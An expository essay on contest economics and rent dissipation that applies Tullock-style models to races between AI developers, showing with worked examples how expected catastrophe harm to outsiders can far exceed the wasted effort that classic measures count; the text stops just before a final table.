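# Wasted Effort and Catastrophe Risk in AI Races: What Contest Models Count as the Cost of Competition

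## What does rent dissipation measure?

In economics, a contest is a competition in which each side spends effort to raise its chance of winning a prize and cannot get that effort back, whether it wins or loses. In an ordinary auction, by contrast, only the winner pays. Firms lobbying for the same import licence are in a contest, as are the two sides of a lawsuit and laboratories racing for one patent. Economists built the theory largely to work out what lobbying costs a society, and some researchers now apply it to races between teams building advanced AI.

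The standard measure of cost in this theory is rent dissipation. A rent here is a prize that exists no matter who wins it, such as a monopoly that a government will grant to someone. The contest decides who gets the rent but doesn't add to it, so whatever the contestants spend on winning counts as a loss. Economists express that loss as the dissipation ratio, X/V, where X is total effort and V is the value of the prize. At a ratio of 0.5, the contestants have together spent half the prize's value.

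That ratio does not account for accidents. This matters little for lobbying but a great deal for a race towards a technology that could cause a catastrophe, because of how economists derive the ratio and what they assume in doing so.

### What rivals spend in equilibrium

How much a contestant should spend depends on what the others spend, so economists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The standard model is the Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock. In its simplest form, a player's chance of winning equals its share of total effort, as in a raffle where every ticket costs the same.

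Take n identical players who value the prize at V, pay 1 for each unit of effort and care only about their average gain (economists call such players risk-neutral). Write x for one player's effort and Y for the combined effort of its rivals. The player expects to gain

V · x/(x + Y) − x.

A little more effort raises the expected prize at the rate V·Y/(x + Y)² and costs 1 per unit. The player therefore keeps adding effort until the two are equal:

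V·Y/(x + Y)² = 1.

Since the players are identical, look for an equilibrium in which all of them spend the same amount. Then Y = (n − 1)x and x + Y = nx, and the condition becomes V(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1, which gives

x = (n − 1)V/n².

Multiplying by n gives total effort, X = (n − 1)V/n, and a dissipation ratio of (n − 1)/n. Each player wins the prize with probability 1/n, so after paying for its effort it keeps V/n − (n − 1)V/n² = V/n² on average. For a prize of 100:

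| Players | Each spends | Total effort | Each keeps, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

The first row is easy to check by hand. Against a rival who spends 25, a player who also spends 25 expects 50 − 25 = 25. Spending 20 instead yields about 24.4, and spending 30 yields about 24.5, so either change would leave the player worse off.

Both players would be better off if each spent 5, since the odds would still be even and each would keep 45. But neither can hold the other to such a deal, and each would have a strong temptation to outspend a rival who spent only 5. This happens because of an external harm, an expected loss that one contestant's choice imposes on others and that the contestant does not count. At the equilibrium, one more unit of effort raises a player's expected prize by one unit, all of it taken from the other players'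 expected winnings. The players as a group therefore lose the extra unit of effort and gain nothing.

Tullock's general version raises effort to a power r, so that a player's chance is its own xʳ divided by the sum of everybody's. The exponent sets how decisive a lead is. A player who outspends a single rival two to one wins two times in three when r = 1 and four times in five when r = 2. The same steps as before give

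X = r(n − 1)V/n.

More decisive contests use up more of the prize, up to a limit. Each player's expected gain is V/n − r(n − 1)V/n², which turns negative once r exceeds n/(n − 1). A player would then rather stay out, so the formula holds only for r ≤ n/(n − 1). This limit is 2 for two players, 1.25 for five, and about 1.11 for ten. At the limit, X equals V, and the contestants as a group gain nothing.

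Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, analysed contests that the biggest spender always wins. No fixed outlay can be an equilibrium, because a rival who foresees it will spend slightly more, so contestants have to randomise. With two contestants, each picks an outlay between 0 and the prize's value, V, with every amount equally likely. For a prize of 100, they spend 50 each on average and 100 together, although the total in a single contest might be 20 or 180. Hillman and Samet proved that the average total equals V for any number of contestants, so two rivals waste as much on average as twenty. In the simple Tullock contest, two rivals waste only half the prize.

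Their result does not hold for contestants who dislike risk, who spend less than V in total. A minimum stake also lowers spending a little. If nobody can enter for less than 10, two rivals competing for a prize worth 100 spend 99 in total on average, because there is a 1 percent chance that both stay out and nobody wins the prize.

### Where the measure came from

The idea of rent dissipation predates the formula. In the 1950s and 1960s, economists kept getting tiny numbers when they tried to measure the harm from monopolies and tariffs. Two American studies of monopoly put the loss at 0.07 and 0.01 percent of national product. These studies counted only the loss from purchases that buyers gave up because of the higher price. They treated the extra money that the remaining buyers paid as a transfer, a loss to those buyers and an equal gain to the monopolist.

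*The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (Tullock, 1967) answered that puzzle by arguing that people will spend real resources to obtain a transfer. A later memoir, *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (Tullock, 2003), illustrated the point with a firm that could earn a monopoly profit of $100 by first spending $99 to drive out its rivals. The firm's books would show a profit of $1, and a statistician would conclude that the monopoly hardly mattered. Theft is similar in that the stolen goods only change hands, but thieves put work into stealing and their victims spend money on protection.

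The term "rent seeking" dates from 1974, when Krueger published *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, in which she reached much the same theory by studying import licences. In one of her examples of waste, a government hands out licences in proportion to factory capacity, so a firm with idle machines may still build more plant to get more licences, even though the total number is fixed. Krueger estimated that rents came to 7.3 percent of national income in India in 1964, and that import licences alone were worth about 15 percent of national product in Turkey in 1968. In her model, the cost of rent seeking equals the value of the rents, but she added that her figures measure waste only if people compete for the licences.

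Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, turned this into a rule of thumb. If anyone can compete for a monopoly, and the cost of competing does not rise as more people try, then rivals will spend until the expected profit is zero and the whole rent is gone. Ten firms with equal chances at a monopoly worth $1 million will each spend $100,000. Posner thought nobody had noticed this spending because most of it goes into failed attempts, such as unsuccessful lobbying campaigns. Hillman and Samet point out that the rule is convenient because an economist who trusts it can infer the waste from the value of the prize, without finding out what each lobbyist spent.

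Posner assumed this free competition rather than deriving it from the choices of a few rivals. Tullock's 1980 contest model derived spending from such choices and gave a lower figure. With r = 1, Posner's ten firms would spend $90,000 each, leaving a tenth of the rent.

Actual spending on lobbying seems to fall well below either figure, and is often very small next to the favours at stake. Economists call this the Tullock paradox. Volunteers in laboratory contests, by contrast, tend to spend too much. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2022), in *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests*, offer one way to reconcile the two findings. If each extra dollar of winnings matters less to people than the one before, they will compete hard for small prizes and less hard for large ones. For a prize that the players share, their dissipation ratio is (n − 1)/n multiplied by the value a player puts on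 one more dollar at its equilibrium share. This ratio can be above or below 1, so even for pure lobbying, the size of the prize alone doesn't reliably predict the effort.

### When effort is the whole social cost

Even if an economist measures X correctly, treating it as the full cost of the contest to society assumes that the prize is a transfer, that the effort produces nothing useful, and that the effort harms nobody outside the contest.

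The transfer assumption means that V does not change with the rivals' effort, so contests whose prize grows or shrinks with effort need separate treatment. The effort must consist of real resources such as labour and equipment. A bribe is in itself a transfer, but Posner and Krueger both argued that bribes indirectly use up real resources, because people compete for the posts in which officials collect them.

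The assumption that effort is useless fits lobbying fairly well but other cases less well. Posner discussed airlines whose fares a regulator had fixed above cost. They competed by improving their service until the extra profit was gone, and he conceded that not all of this spending was wasted, since passengers got some benefit from the better service. He allowed a larger exception for patents, because the prospect of a monopoly can draw money into invention that would otherwise attract too little.

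A monopoly does harm outsiders, namely consumers. Posner counted that loss separately and added it to the rent. Because the loss comes from the monopoly price, it is no greater when ten firms have lobbied for the monopoly than when two have.

Research races break the assumption of useless effort outright, and the model in Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, shows how. Each of n identical firms makes one investment in research. The investment buys a discovery rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the firm succeeds, and the first firm to succeed takes the prize. The probability that a given firm has won by time t is then the product of two terms:

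(its own discovery rate ÷ the sum of all the rates) × (1 − e^(−(sum of all the rates) × t)).

The first term is a Tullock contest with discovery rates in place of effort. The second is the probability that someone has made the discovery by time t, which has no counterpart in lobbying. A firm with a discovery rate of 0.1 a year takes ten years on average to succeed. With two such firms, the first success takes five years on average. Society pays for two research programmes but gets the invention an average of five years sooner, so the second programme shouldn't be written off as waste.

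Loury found that when more firms join, each one invests less but the discovery still comes earlier, given a mild condition on how firms react to one another. He also found that for any fixed number of firms, each invests more than would be best for the group because it ignores how this lowers its rivals' chances, the same external harm as in the raffle. Too many firms also enter in his model, since they keep joining as long as any expected profit remains.

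Part of X in a research race is waste and part of it buys something, and economists disagree about the balance. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* reaches a conclusion close to Loury's. Some duplication is worth having in its model, since a second attempt raises the chance that anyone succeeds, but competition may still produce too much of it. By contrast, Sah and Stiglitz, in *The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, let each firm run several projects at once and had the firms compete on price afterwards. They found that the total amount of research does not depend on the number of firms and is less than society would want. The balance therefore depends largely on who collects the benefits of an invention. Loury assumes in his welfare comparison that the prize is worth the same to the winner as to society. When an invention is worth far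 more to its users than to its owner, a race that looks wasteful on his accounting may be too slow.

Loury's model also doesn't allow any firm to pull ahead, because firms invest once and past work has no effect on today's chance of success. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* makes this objection and argues that when experience does count, a follower will drop out unless it can jump past the leader. Spending in such a race could be far lower than you would expect from the number of interested firms.

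These disputes are all about how much of the effort is wasted. A firm's research cannot injure a bystander in any of these models, so the worst a research race can do is spend too much money. That limit does not hold when the technology is dangerous. For example, suppose two contests each have two players, a prize of 100 and total spending of 50. The players spend the money on lobbyists in the first contest and, in the second, on hurried tests that carry a 1 percent chance of an accident costing outsiders 20,000. The expected harm to outsiders in the second contest is 200, four times the effort, and neither player has any reason to count it. The dissipation ratio does not include this harm, so it is 0.5 in both contests.

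## What changes when total effort raises the chance of catastrophe?

In the example of the hurried tests, the players spent 50 and faced a 1 percent chance of an accident, and neither number affected the other. In a real race they would affect each other, because harder racing makes an accident more likely, and players who expect an accident have less to gain from racing. To work out how this changes waste and risk, a modeller first has to decide what determines the chance of a catastrophe, and the published models of AI races differ on this.

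A model can add up the danger from everyone's effort, as Gan (2026) does in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Every laboratory's research adds to a common hazard, and a catastrophe that starts in any laboratory wipes out what all of them hoped to earn. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, instead count only the winner's precautions, so a careless team that loses does no damage. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, tie the risk to the most advanced system, so a firm that stays behind the leader adds no danger.

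The total-effort rule suits accidents that can happen in any competitor's laboratory during the race. It also allows the simplest comparison with rent dissipation, because the same quantity, X, measures the waste and raises the risk.

### Prizes that shrink or grow with effort

Economists studied contests in which effort changes the prize well before anyone modelled AI races. In 1996, Alexeev and Leitzel modelled "rent shrinking", in which the prize loses value as the contestants spend more. Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2010), in *A generalized Tullock contest*, fit that model and several others into one general two-player contest. They give patent races as an example, because a rival's spending can reduce what the patent is worth to the winner. In their version of rent shrinking, each unit the loser spends reduces the winner's prize by one unit. Each player then spends a fifth of the original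 prize, compared with a quarter in the standard contest.

For a prize of 100, total effort falls from 50 in the standard contest to 40, but the players' combined loss rises from 50 to 60. They spend 40 on effort, and the loser's share of that effort, 20, also reduces the prize, so the winner collects only 80. The dissipation ratio makes this contest look less wasteful than the standard one because it leaves out the destroyed part of the prize.

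Effort falls here because the damage hits only the winner, which makes winning less attractive. Chowdhury and Sheremeta's general formula shows how much depends on this. When both players pay for their own effort whatever happens, and the loser gets no prize, each spends

V/(4 − b₁ + b₂),

where b₁ is what one unit of the rival's effort adds to the winner's payoff and b₂ is what it adds to the loser's. Rent shrinking has b₁ = −1 and b₂ = 0, which gives V/5. Now suppose that the rival's effort does the same damage to a player whether it wins or loses, so that both numbers are −1. They cancel, and each player spends V/4 again, exactly as if there were no damage at all. With a prize of 100, each player spends 25, suffers another 25 of damage from its rival and expects to keep nothing. A player can't escape that damage by winning or by losing, so the damage has no bearing on how hard it competes.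 Much of the harm in a catastrophe is like this.

Chung, also in 1996, studied the opposite case, in which the prize grows with total effort. In the linear version that Chowdhury and Sheremeta give, each unit of effort adds a fraction a to the winner's prize, and each player spends V/[4(1 − a)]. With an initial prize of 100 and a = 0.5, each spends 50. Total effort is 100 and the prize grows to 150, so the players keep 50 between them, the same as if effort had added nothing to the prize. They still spend too much, because players give up 1 for each unit of effort and it adds only 0.5 to the prize. The dissipation ratio is a poor guide here too, since total effort equals the original prize but the players still keep 50.

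According to *War, labor tournaments, and contest payoffs* (Shaffer, 2006), when prizes change with effort, contestants adjust their effort to offset part of the change. Their net payoffs stay the same if the prize is linear in effort. They can be larger if the prize is concave, as Chung's was, meaning that each further unit of effort adds less to the prize or takes more away. The linear result also holds for a prize that shrinks with the effort of both players. If every unit that either player spends takes one unit off a prize of 100, each player spends 12.5. Total effort is then 25 and the prize shrinks by another 25, so the combined loss is 50, as in the standard contest. The classic measure counts only effort, so it would miss the half of the loss that comes from the smaller prize.

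To compare waste with catastrophe risk, a model must also let effort change the probability of a disaster and include outsiders who can lose something.

### A contest with a catastrophe in it

The model that follows is the author's own illustration, and its round numbers do not describe any actual race. Take n identical players in a simple Tullock contest for a prize V. Every unit of effort, whoever spends it, adds h to the cumulative hazard, so the cumulative hazard is H = hX and the probability of catastrophe is

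p = 1 − e^(−hX).

The formula uses an exponential because probabilities do not add up when a further unit of effort can only cause a catastrophe that has not already happened. Gan makes the same conversion, with the hazard building up month by month. At 2 percent a month, for example, it adds up to 0.48 after two years, but the probability of catastrophe is only about 38 percent.

The formula can also describe a disaster that strikes when total effort crosses an unknown threshold. Fudenberg and Koh point out that a constant hazard corresponds to a threshold with an exponential distribution. The average threshold is 1/h, so with h = 0.001, the players would on average have to spend 1,000 before disaster struck, ten times the value of a prize of 100.

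A catastrophe destroys the prize. It also costs each contestant a private loss D and costs everybody else an outside loss L. A player who spends x therefore expects to gain

e^(−hX) · (x/X) · V − pD − x.

The first term is the chance of no catastrophe, times the chance of winning, times the prize. L does not appear, because it falls on other people.

One more unit of effort raises the player's chance of winning at the rate (X − x)/X², as in the standard contest. It also raises the probability of catastrophe at the rate h·e^(−hX), and a catastrophe would cost this player its expected share of the prize, Vx/X, plus D. The effort itself costs 1. The player stops when the gain just covers these costs:

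e^(−hX) [V(X − x)/X² − hVx/X − hD] = 1.

Since the players are identical, x = X/n in equilibrium, and the condition becomes

e^(−hX) [(n − 1)V/(nX) − hV/n − hD] = 1.

When h = 0, this gives the standard result, X = (n − 1)V/n. For other values of h, X has no simple formula, but the left side equals 1 at only one level of total effort, which you can find quickly with a spreadsheet.

The social cost is X + pL, the wasted effort plus the expected harm to outsiders. The contestants' own losses in a catastrophe come on top of that, but they are small beside L in the examples here. For V = 100, h = 0.001, D = 0 and L = 10,000:

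| Players | Total effort if h = 0 | Total effort (X) | Probability of catastrophe (p) | Expected outside harm (pL) | Social cost (X + pL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 45.6 | 4.5% | 446 | 491 |
| 5 | 80 | 73.0 | 7.0% | 704 | 777 |
| 10 | 90 | 82.1 | 7.9% | 789 | 871 |

Readers can check the row for five players by hand. Each player spends 14.6 and expects to keep 3.99. If one player spent 10 while the others still spent 14.6, it would expect to keep about 3.65, and if it spent 20, about 3.58.

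The danger lowers total effort by about 9 percent in every row, mostly because a prize that may not survive is worth less. If the five players took the danger as given and ignored the effect of their own effort on it, they would still cut their total from 80 to about 74.3. Only the remaining drop, from 74.3 to 73.0, comes from caution about causing the catastrophe.

That worry is so weak because each player has little at stake. At the equilibrium with five players, one more unit of effort raises the probability of catastrophe by 0.00093. The player who spends it would lose only a one-in-five chance at 100 in a catastrophe, so the added risk lowers that player's expected payoff by about 0.02. The same unit raises outsiders' expected loss by 9.3. Nothing in the contest makes the player take that external harm into account, though a tax on effort could.

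### When the harm exceeds the waste

The expected harm to outsiders, pL, is larger than the wasted effort, X, whenever

L > X/p.

In the three rows of the table, the break-even loss X/p is 1,023, 1,037 and 1,042, so it hardly depends on the number of players. This is because p is close to hX when risks are small. Each unit of effort then adds 1 to the waste and about hL to the expected harm, so the harm is larger once L exceeds about 1/h. A closer estimate of the break-even point is 1/h + X/2, which is slightly higher because p is slightly less than hX.

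The break-even rule shows when the classic measure, the dissipation ratio, is good enough. If an accident would cause outsiders a loss of 100, equal to the prize, the five players waste 73 in effort and impose an expected harm of 7, so counting only the effort captures most of the social cost. If the loss is 10,000, the dissipation ratio is still 0.73, but the social cost is nearly eight times the prize.

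Even when the hazard is very small, the expected harm from a catastrophe can exceed the wasted effort that the classic measure counts. Suppose each unit of effort carries a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. Five players competing for a prize of 100 then put in almost exactly 80 units of effort in total, which creates a risk of about 0.008 percent. The expected harm exceeds the waste if a catastrophe would harm outsiders by more than about 1 million, or 10,000 times the prize. That threshold would be absurdly high for the failure of one firm's product, but a disaster that killed a large part of humanity could easily exceed it.

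Posner's shortcut estimates the waste from the value of the prize, but there is no similar shortcut for the harm. Calculating the harm requires estimates of h and L, and both are guesses for a technology that nobody has built yet. Still, the comparison needs only their product. If the estimate of hL is around 10, as in the table, the harm would exceed the waste even if the estimate of h were five times too high.

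### More danger, less measured waste

Suppose the technology is ten times as dangerous, so that h rises from 0.001 to 0.01 and the average threshold falls from 1,000 to 100. The five players respond by cutting their total spending from 73.0 to about 45.2. But the probability of catastrophe rises from 7 percent to about 36 percent, and the expected harm to outsiders rises from 704 to 3,635. The dissipation ratio falls from 0.73 to 0.45, so the contest is much less wasteful by the classic measure, even though the expected harm is about five times as large.

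The same pattern holds across a wider range of hazards, with n = 5, V = 100, D = 0 and L = 10,000 in every case. The contestants' own loss is their total effort plus the expected loss of the prize, X + pV.

| Hazard per unit of effort (h) | Total effort (X) | Probability of catastrophe (p) | Contestants' own loss (X + pV) | Expected outside harm (pL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 0% | 80.0 | 0 |
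| 0.0001 | 79.2 | 0.8% | 80.0 | 79 |
| 0.001 | 73.0 | 7.0% | 80.1 | 704 |
| 0.01 | 45.2 | 36.3% | 81.5 | 3,635 |
| 0.1 | 13.6 | 74.3% | 87.9 | 7,429 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 91.7% | 94.2 | 9,173 |

These movements don't depend on the numbers chosen. A higher h lowers the left side of the equilibrium condition at any given level of effort, so the players must spend less to bring it back to 1. To see what happens to the risk, write the condition in terms of cumulative hazard, H = hX:

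(n − 1)V/(nH) − V/n − D = e^H/h.

As H rises, the left side falls and the right side grows. A higher h makes the right side smaller, so H has to rise until the two are equal again. In this model, a more dangerous technology therefore always reduces effort, but by less than in proportion to the danger, so the probability of catastrophe rises. This holds for any number of players, any prize and any private loss.

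The column for the contestants' own loss is perhaps the most worrying. As h rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the risk grows from under 1 percent to 36 percent, but the contestants as a group are only 1.5 worse off. They lose more of the prize to catastrophes but save nearly as much on effort. This is Shaffer's offsetting again, though only approximate here because the exponential is not linear. The contestants would therefore give up at most 1.5 between them to have the safer technology, while outsiders would gain about 3,556 from the change.

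Players do not fully offset the danger because effort is costly. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a Tullock contest in which players choose how far to loosen the restrictions on a risky technology. Loosening them costs nothing, so only the risk holds players back. In the paper's worked example, where the risk rises linearly, the equilibrium probability of catastrophe does not depend on the slope, as long as players stop short of the maximum. If the technology is twice as dangerous, they loosen the restrictions half as far and the risk stays the same. When effort is costly and the hazard is low, players stop mainly because of the cost of effort, well before the risk alone would stop them. A rise in h therefore pushes the risk up towards the level they would accept if effort were free.

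### How far private loss restrains the players

That level follows from the condition in terms of H. As h grows without limit, the right side, e^H/h, shrinks to zero. The left side must do the same, so cumulative hazard approaches

H = (n − 1)V/(V + nD).

With five players and no private loss, the limit is 4, which means a 98 percent probability of catastrophe. Contestants who can lose only the prize accept this risk because a player who holds back gives up most of its chance of winning and removes only part of the danger.

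Private loss, meaning what each contestant loses in a catastrophe beyond the prize, changes this a great deal. The table varies that loss and keeps n = 5 and V = 100.

| Private loss (D) | Total effort at h = 0.001 | p at h = 0.001 | Limit of p as h grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.0 | 7.0% | 98.2% |
| 100 | 67.3 | 6.5% | 48.7% |
| 1,000 | 38.8 | 3.8% | 7.5% |
| 10,000 | 7.3 | 0.7% | 0.8% |

Cumulative hazard stays below V/D, the value of the prize divided by each contestant's loss in a catastrophe, however many players there are and however dangerous the technology is. If each contestant would lose a hundred times the value of the prize, the probability of catastrophe cannot exceed 1 percent. This is the best argument for expecting rivals to restrain themselves, and it is somewhat persuasive when the disaster would kill the people running the race.

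How much this should reassure outsiders depends on L, their loss from a catastrophe. Suppose the private loss is 10,000 and L is 1 million. At h = 0.001, the contestants spend only 7.3 in total, and the dissipation ratio of 0.07 suggests that the contest wastes almost nothing. But the 0.7 percent risk of catastrophe gives outsiders an expected loss of 7,200, about a thousand times the total effort. Private loss reduces both the wasted effort and the expected harm to outsiders, but the ratio of harm to effort stays at roughly hL.

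The contestants might also agree on a speed limit that binds all of them, which would make them count the losses they impose on one another. They would still have no reason to count L. In Gan's scenario, three racing labs run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, and the research rate that is best for the three labs jointly lowers it to 6 percent. Gan takes the 75 percent figure from another group's worked example as an assumption, so neither number is a forecast. Even labs acting together accept the 6 percent risk, because delay postpones their earnings and the calculation leaves out losses to anyone else.

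### What depends on the choice of formula

It would be easy to take the exact percentages in this model too seriously, and some of its results are sturdier than others. The exponential can go without much changing. Suppose instead that the probability of catastrophe is simply hX, which amounts to a hidden threshold that is equally likely to lie anywhere up to 1/h. With D = 0, the equilibrium then has an exact solution:

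X = [(n − 1)V/n]/(1 + hV).

For five players and a prize of 100, raising h from 0.001 to 0.01 cuts total effort from 72.7 to 40 and raises the risk from 7.3 to 40 percent. These numbers are close to the earlier ones and move in the same directions. The contestants' own loss is exactly 80 in both cases, as Shaffer's linear result implies. The limit changes more, because the risk now approaches 80 percent as h grows, instead of 98 percent.

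Contestants reduce their effort as the danger rises only because they would lose something in a catastrophe. If it hurt only outsiders and left the prize intact, five players would spend 80 in total whatever the hazard h, and raising h from 0.001 to 0.01 would increase the risk of catastrophe from 7.7 to 55 percent. Measured waste would stay the same while expected harm grew about sevenfold. This case may describe slow or diffuse harms, such as pollution, better than it describes a disaster that ends the industry.

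Because of the Tullock formula, total effort never reaches zero in this model, however terrible the catastrophe. When rivals make almost no effort, a player can win almost for certain with a tiny effort of its own. In Gan's contest, the odds depend on the gap between arrival dates, so a one-month lead is worth the same whether the labs are all fast or all slow. If the odds depended in the same way on the gap between efforts, a small effort would gain only a small advantage, and a dangerous enough technology could stop the race altogether.

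Whether adding players raises the risk depends on how their efforts combine. In the first table, the risk rises from 4.5 percent with two players to 7.9 percent with ten, because total effort grows even though each player spends less. If the hazard instead depends on the largest single effort, with h still at 0.001, the risk in the most cautious equilibrium falls from about 2.3 percent with two players to 1.5 percent with five and 0.9 percent with ten. Polborn, who also ties the risk to the least restrained player, finds that two rivals are the worst case, provided that nobody values winning more than avoiding the catastrophe.

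Players in the model also pay for their own effort, win or lose. Chowdhury and Sheremeta cover a contest in which entrepreneurs borrow money for research and go bankrupt if they lose, so only the winner repays. Without any catastrophe, two such players each spend a third of the prize, instead of the quarter they would spend if they used their own money. If a catastrophe also cancels the debt, two borrowers competing for a prize of 100 at h = 0.001 spend 63.8 in total and run a 6.2 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 45.6 and 4.5 percent for two players who use their own money.

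Real contestants are not identical either. Damianov, Sanders and Yildizparlak, in *Asymmetric endogenous prize contests*, gave one of two players a head start and let total performance raise or lower the prize. In both cases there is a single equilibrium if each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, and the underdog spends more than the favourite. Betto and Thomas, in *Asymmetric all-pay auctions with spillovers*, studied contests that the biggest spender always wins. They found that a player with higher costs and a less valuable prize sometimes ends up with the larger payoff. Neither model includes outsiders, so both address how contestants divide the spending and the gains, and bear only indirectly on the risk of catastrophe.

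A deeper objection is that less effort may not mean less risk. In Gan's model, part of the hazard comes from advancing the technology and part from each additional month that a dangerous system exists. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also adds months of exposure at the current level. If safety knowledge did not grow at all, slowing down would only add exposure, so neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would do it. Cutting effort would then raise the risk, and a race with higher total spending would be safer even though it looked more reckless.

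## Does adding teams raise the risk?

In the total-effort model, ten players ran a higher risk than two, but that result depends on adding up everyone's effort. Each team that joins a race adds another place where an accident can happen, but it also makes every other team spend less. Whether it raises the overall risk therefore depends on how much safer a team becomes when it spends less.

### How a team's risk varies with its effort

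The calculations in this part are the author's own. They use each team's spending from the simple Tullock contest and leave out the small reduction in effort that the danger would cause.

Suppose first that effort doesn't affect the risk, and every team that builds the technology has an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that all n teams avoid one is 0.98ⁿ, so the risk is 9.6 percent with five teams and 18.3 percent with ten. The risk approaches certainty as more teams join. This might describe a danger that comes from merely having the system, such as theft.

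If a team's risk is proportional to its effort, the sum of the risks is proportional to total effort, (n − 1)V/n. Adding teams still raises that sum, but never to more than double its level with two teams, because two teams' combined effort already equals half the prize, V, and total effort never exceeds V.

Now suppose that risk is proportional to the square of effort, so that a team working twice as hard is four times as dangerous. This could happen if teams drop their least useful precautions first and give up the vital ones only under heavy pressure. Each team spends (n − 1)V/n², so the sum of n such risks varies as

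n × [(n − 1)/n²]² = (n − 1)²/n³.

That expression is 0.125 for two teams, 0.148 for three, 0.141 for four and 0.081 for ten. The risk peaks at three teams and then falls, because each further team reduces the risk from the others by more than it adds.

The next table compares the three cases. In each, a team that spends 25 runs a 2 percent risk, so the risk is the same in all three when there are two teams.

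| Teams | Each spends | Risk if effort makes no difference | Risk if proportional to effort | Risk if proportional to effort squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 22.2 | 5.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 16 | 9.6% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 9 | 18.3% | 7.0% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 4.8 | 33.2% | 7.3% | 1.4% |

A very large field is safer than a medium-sized one even if risk rises only slightly faster than effort, not just when it rises with the square. If each team's risk is proportional to its effort raised to a power k, with k above 1, the sum across teams peaks near (2k − 1)/(k − 1) teams. That is four teams for k = 1.5 and twelve for k = 1.1. For k = 4 or more, the sum is highest with two teams, as in Polborn's model.

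All of these figures hold only if accidents are independent. If every team copies the same technique and it has a hidden flaw, the combined risk from five teams at 2 percent each may be closer to 2 percent than to 9.6 percent. Adding teams would then raise the risk by less than the table shows.

It is hard to say which column is closest to AI. Some of the danger presumably comes from having a powerful system at all and some from rushing to build it, so AI would fall between the columns. Gan works through a version in which each laboratory adds a fixed hazard of its own, and total risk rises with the number of laboratories even when each one slows down.

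### A race that costs nothing but safety

In a Tullock contest, teams compete by spending. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, released as a report in 2013 and published in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016, they compete by taking fewer safety precautions. Each of n teams has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

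A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. In all the formulas below, e has this meaning and is not the base of the exponential. At e = 0.5, a rival's safe success is worth half as much as the team's own, and at e = 1 it is as bad as a disaster.

The number µ measures how much ability matters compared with carelessness. A team that drops all its precautions gains one point of score. At µ = 4, the strongest possible team has a four-point advantage in ability over the weakest, too large for the weakest to overcome by being reckless. At µ = 0.5, the advantage is at most half a point, so a reckless weak team can beat a careful strong one.

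Total effort in this race is zero, and so is the dissipation ratio, however many teams take part and however badly the race ends. Teams give up only safety. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) reuse the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* and note that the disaster need not be the end of humanity. Every team gets zero after a disaster, and the same would happen if a serious accident led governments to ban the technology.

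The simplest version of the model assumes that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the AI research of their day, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Because nothing distinguishes the teams, they all choose the same safety level s, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n.

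Now let one team cut its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, which turns out to be the same for any number of rivals. Winning gives it s, and watching a rival win gives it (1 − e)s, so winning is worth es more. The cut therefore gains the team ε·es/µ. It costs the team something only if it would have won anyway. That happens with probability 1/n, and in that case its chance of success is lower by ε, so the expected cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

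es/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en).

The probability of disaster is then

1 − µ/(en) when µ < en, and zero otherwise.

Adding teams raises the risk here because it weakens each team's reason to take precautions. A team with many rivals will rarely win, so its own lack of precautions will rarely matter, but a slightly better score still helps it as much as it would with fewer rivals. With µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is zero with two teams, 33 percent with three, 60 percent with five and 80 percent with ten.

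### What the teams know about one another

Suppose next that each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. It wins if all n − 1 rivals are weaker, which has probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium in which every team uses the same rule s(x), with abler teams choosing more safety. Because safety rises with capability, the scores lie closer together than the capabilities do. A cut of ε therefore lets a team overtake rivals who are up to ε/(1 − s′) more capable, where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. Setting the gain from overtaking them equal to the expected cost, and cancelling common factors, leaves

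es(n − 1) = x(1 − s′).

A rule of the form s = kx satisfies this if k = 1/(en − e + 1). A team's safety is therefore x/(en − e + 1), or 1 if that comes to more than 1. To get the risk of the whole race, average 1 − s(x) over the likely capabilities of the winner, who is the ablest of the n teams. The answer is

1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] when µ < en − e + 1,

and

(en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] when µ is larger.

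In the last version, every team knows every capability, and only the two strongest teams matter. Call the gap between them Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up must drop to s − Δ to draw level. Winning that way would give it s − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. The runner-up leaves the leader alone as long as s − Δ is no greater than (1 − e)s, meaning that s is no greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses Δ/e, or full safety if the gap is at least e. Averaging over all possible gaps gives a risk of

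1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] when µ < e,

and

1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] when µ is larger.

With enmity at 0.5 and µ = 4, the three versions give the following risks.

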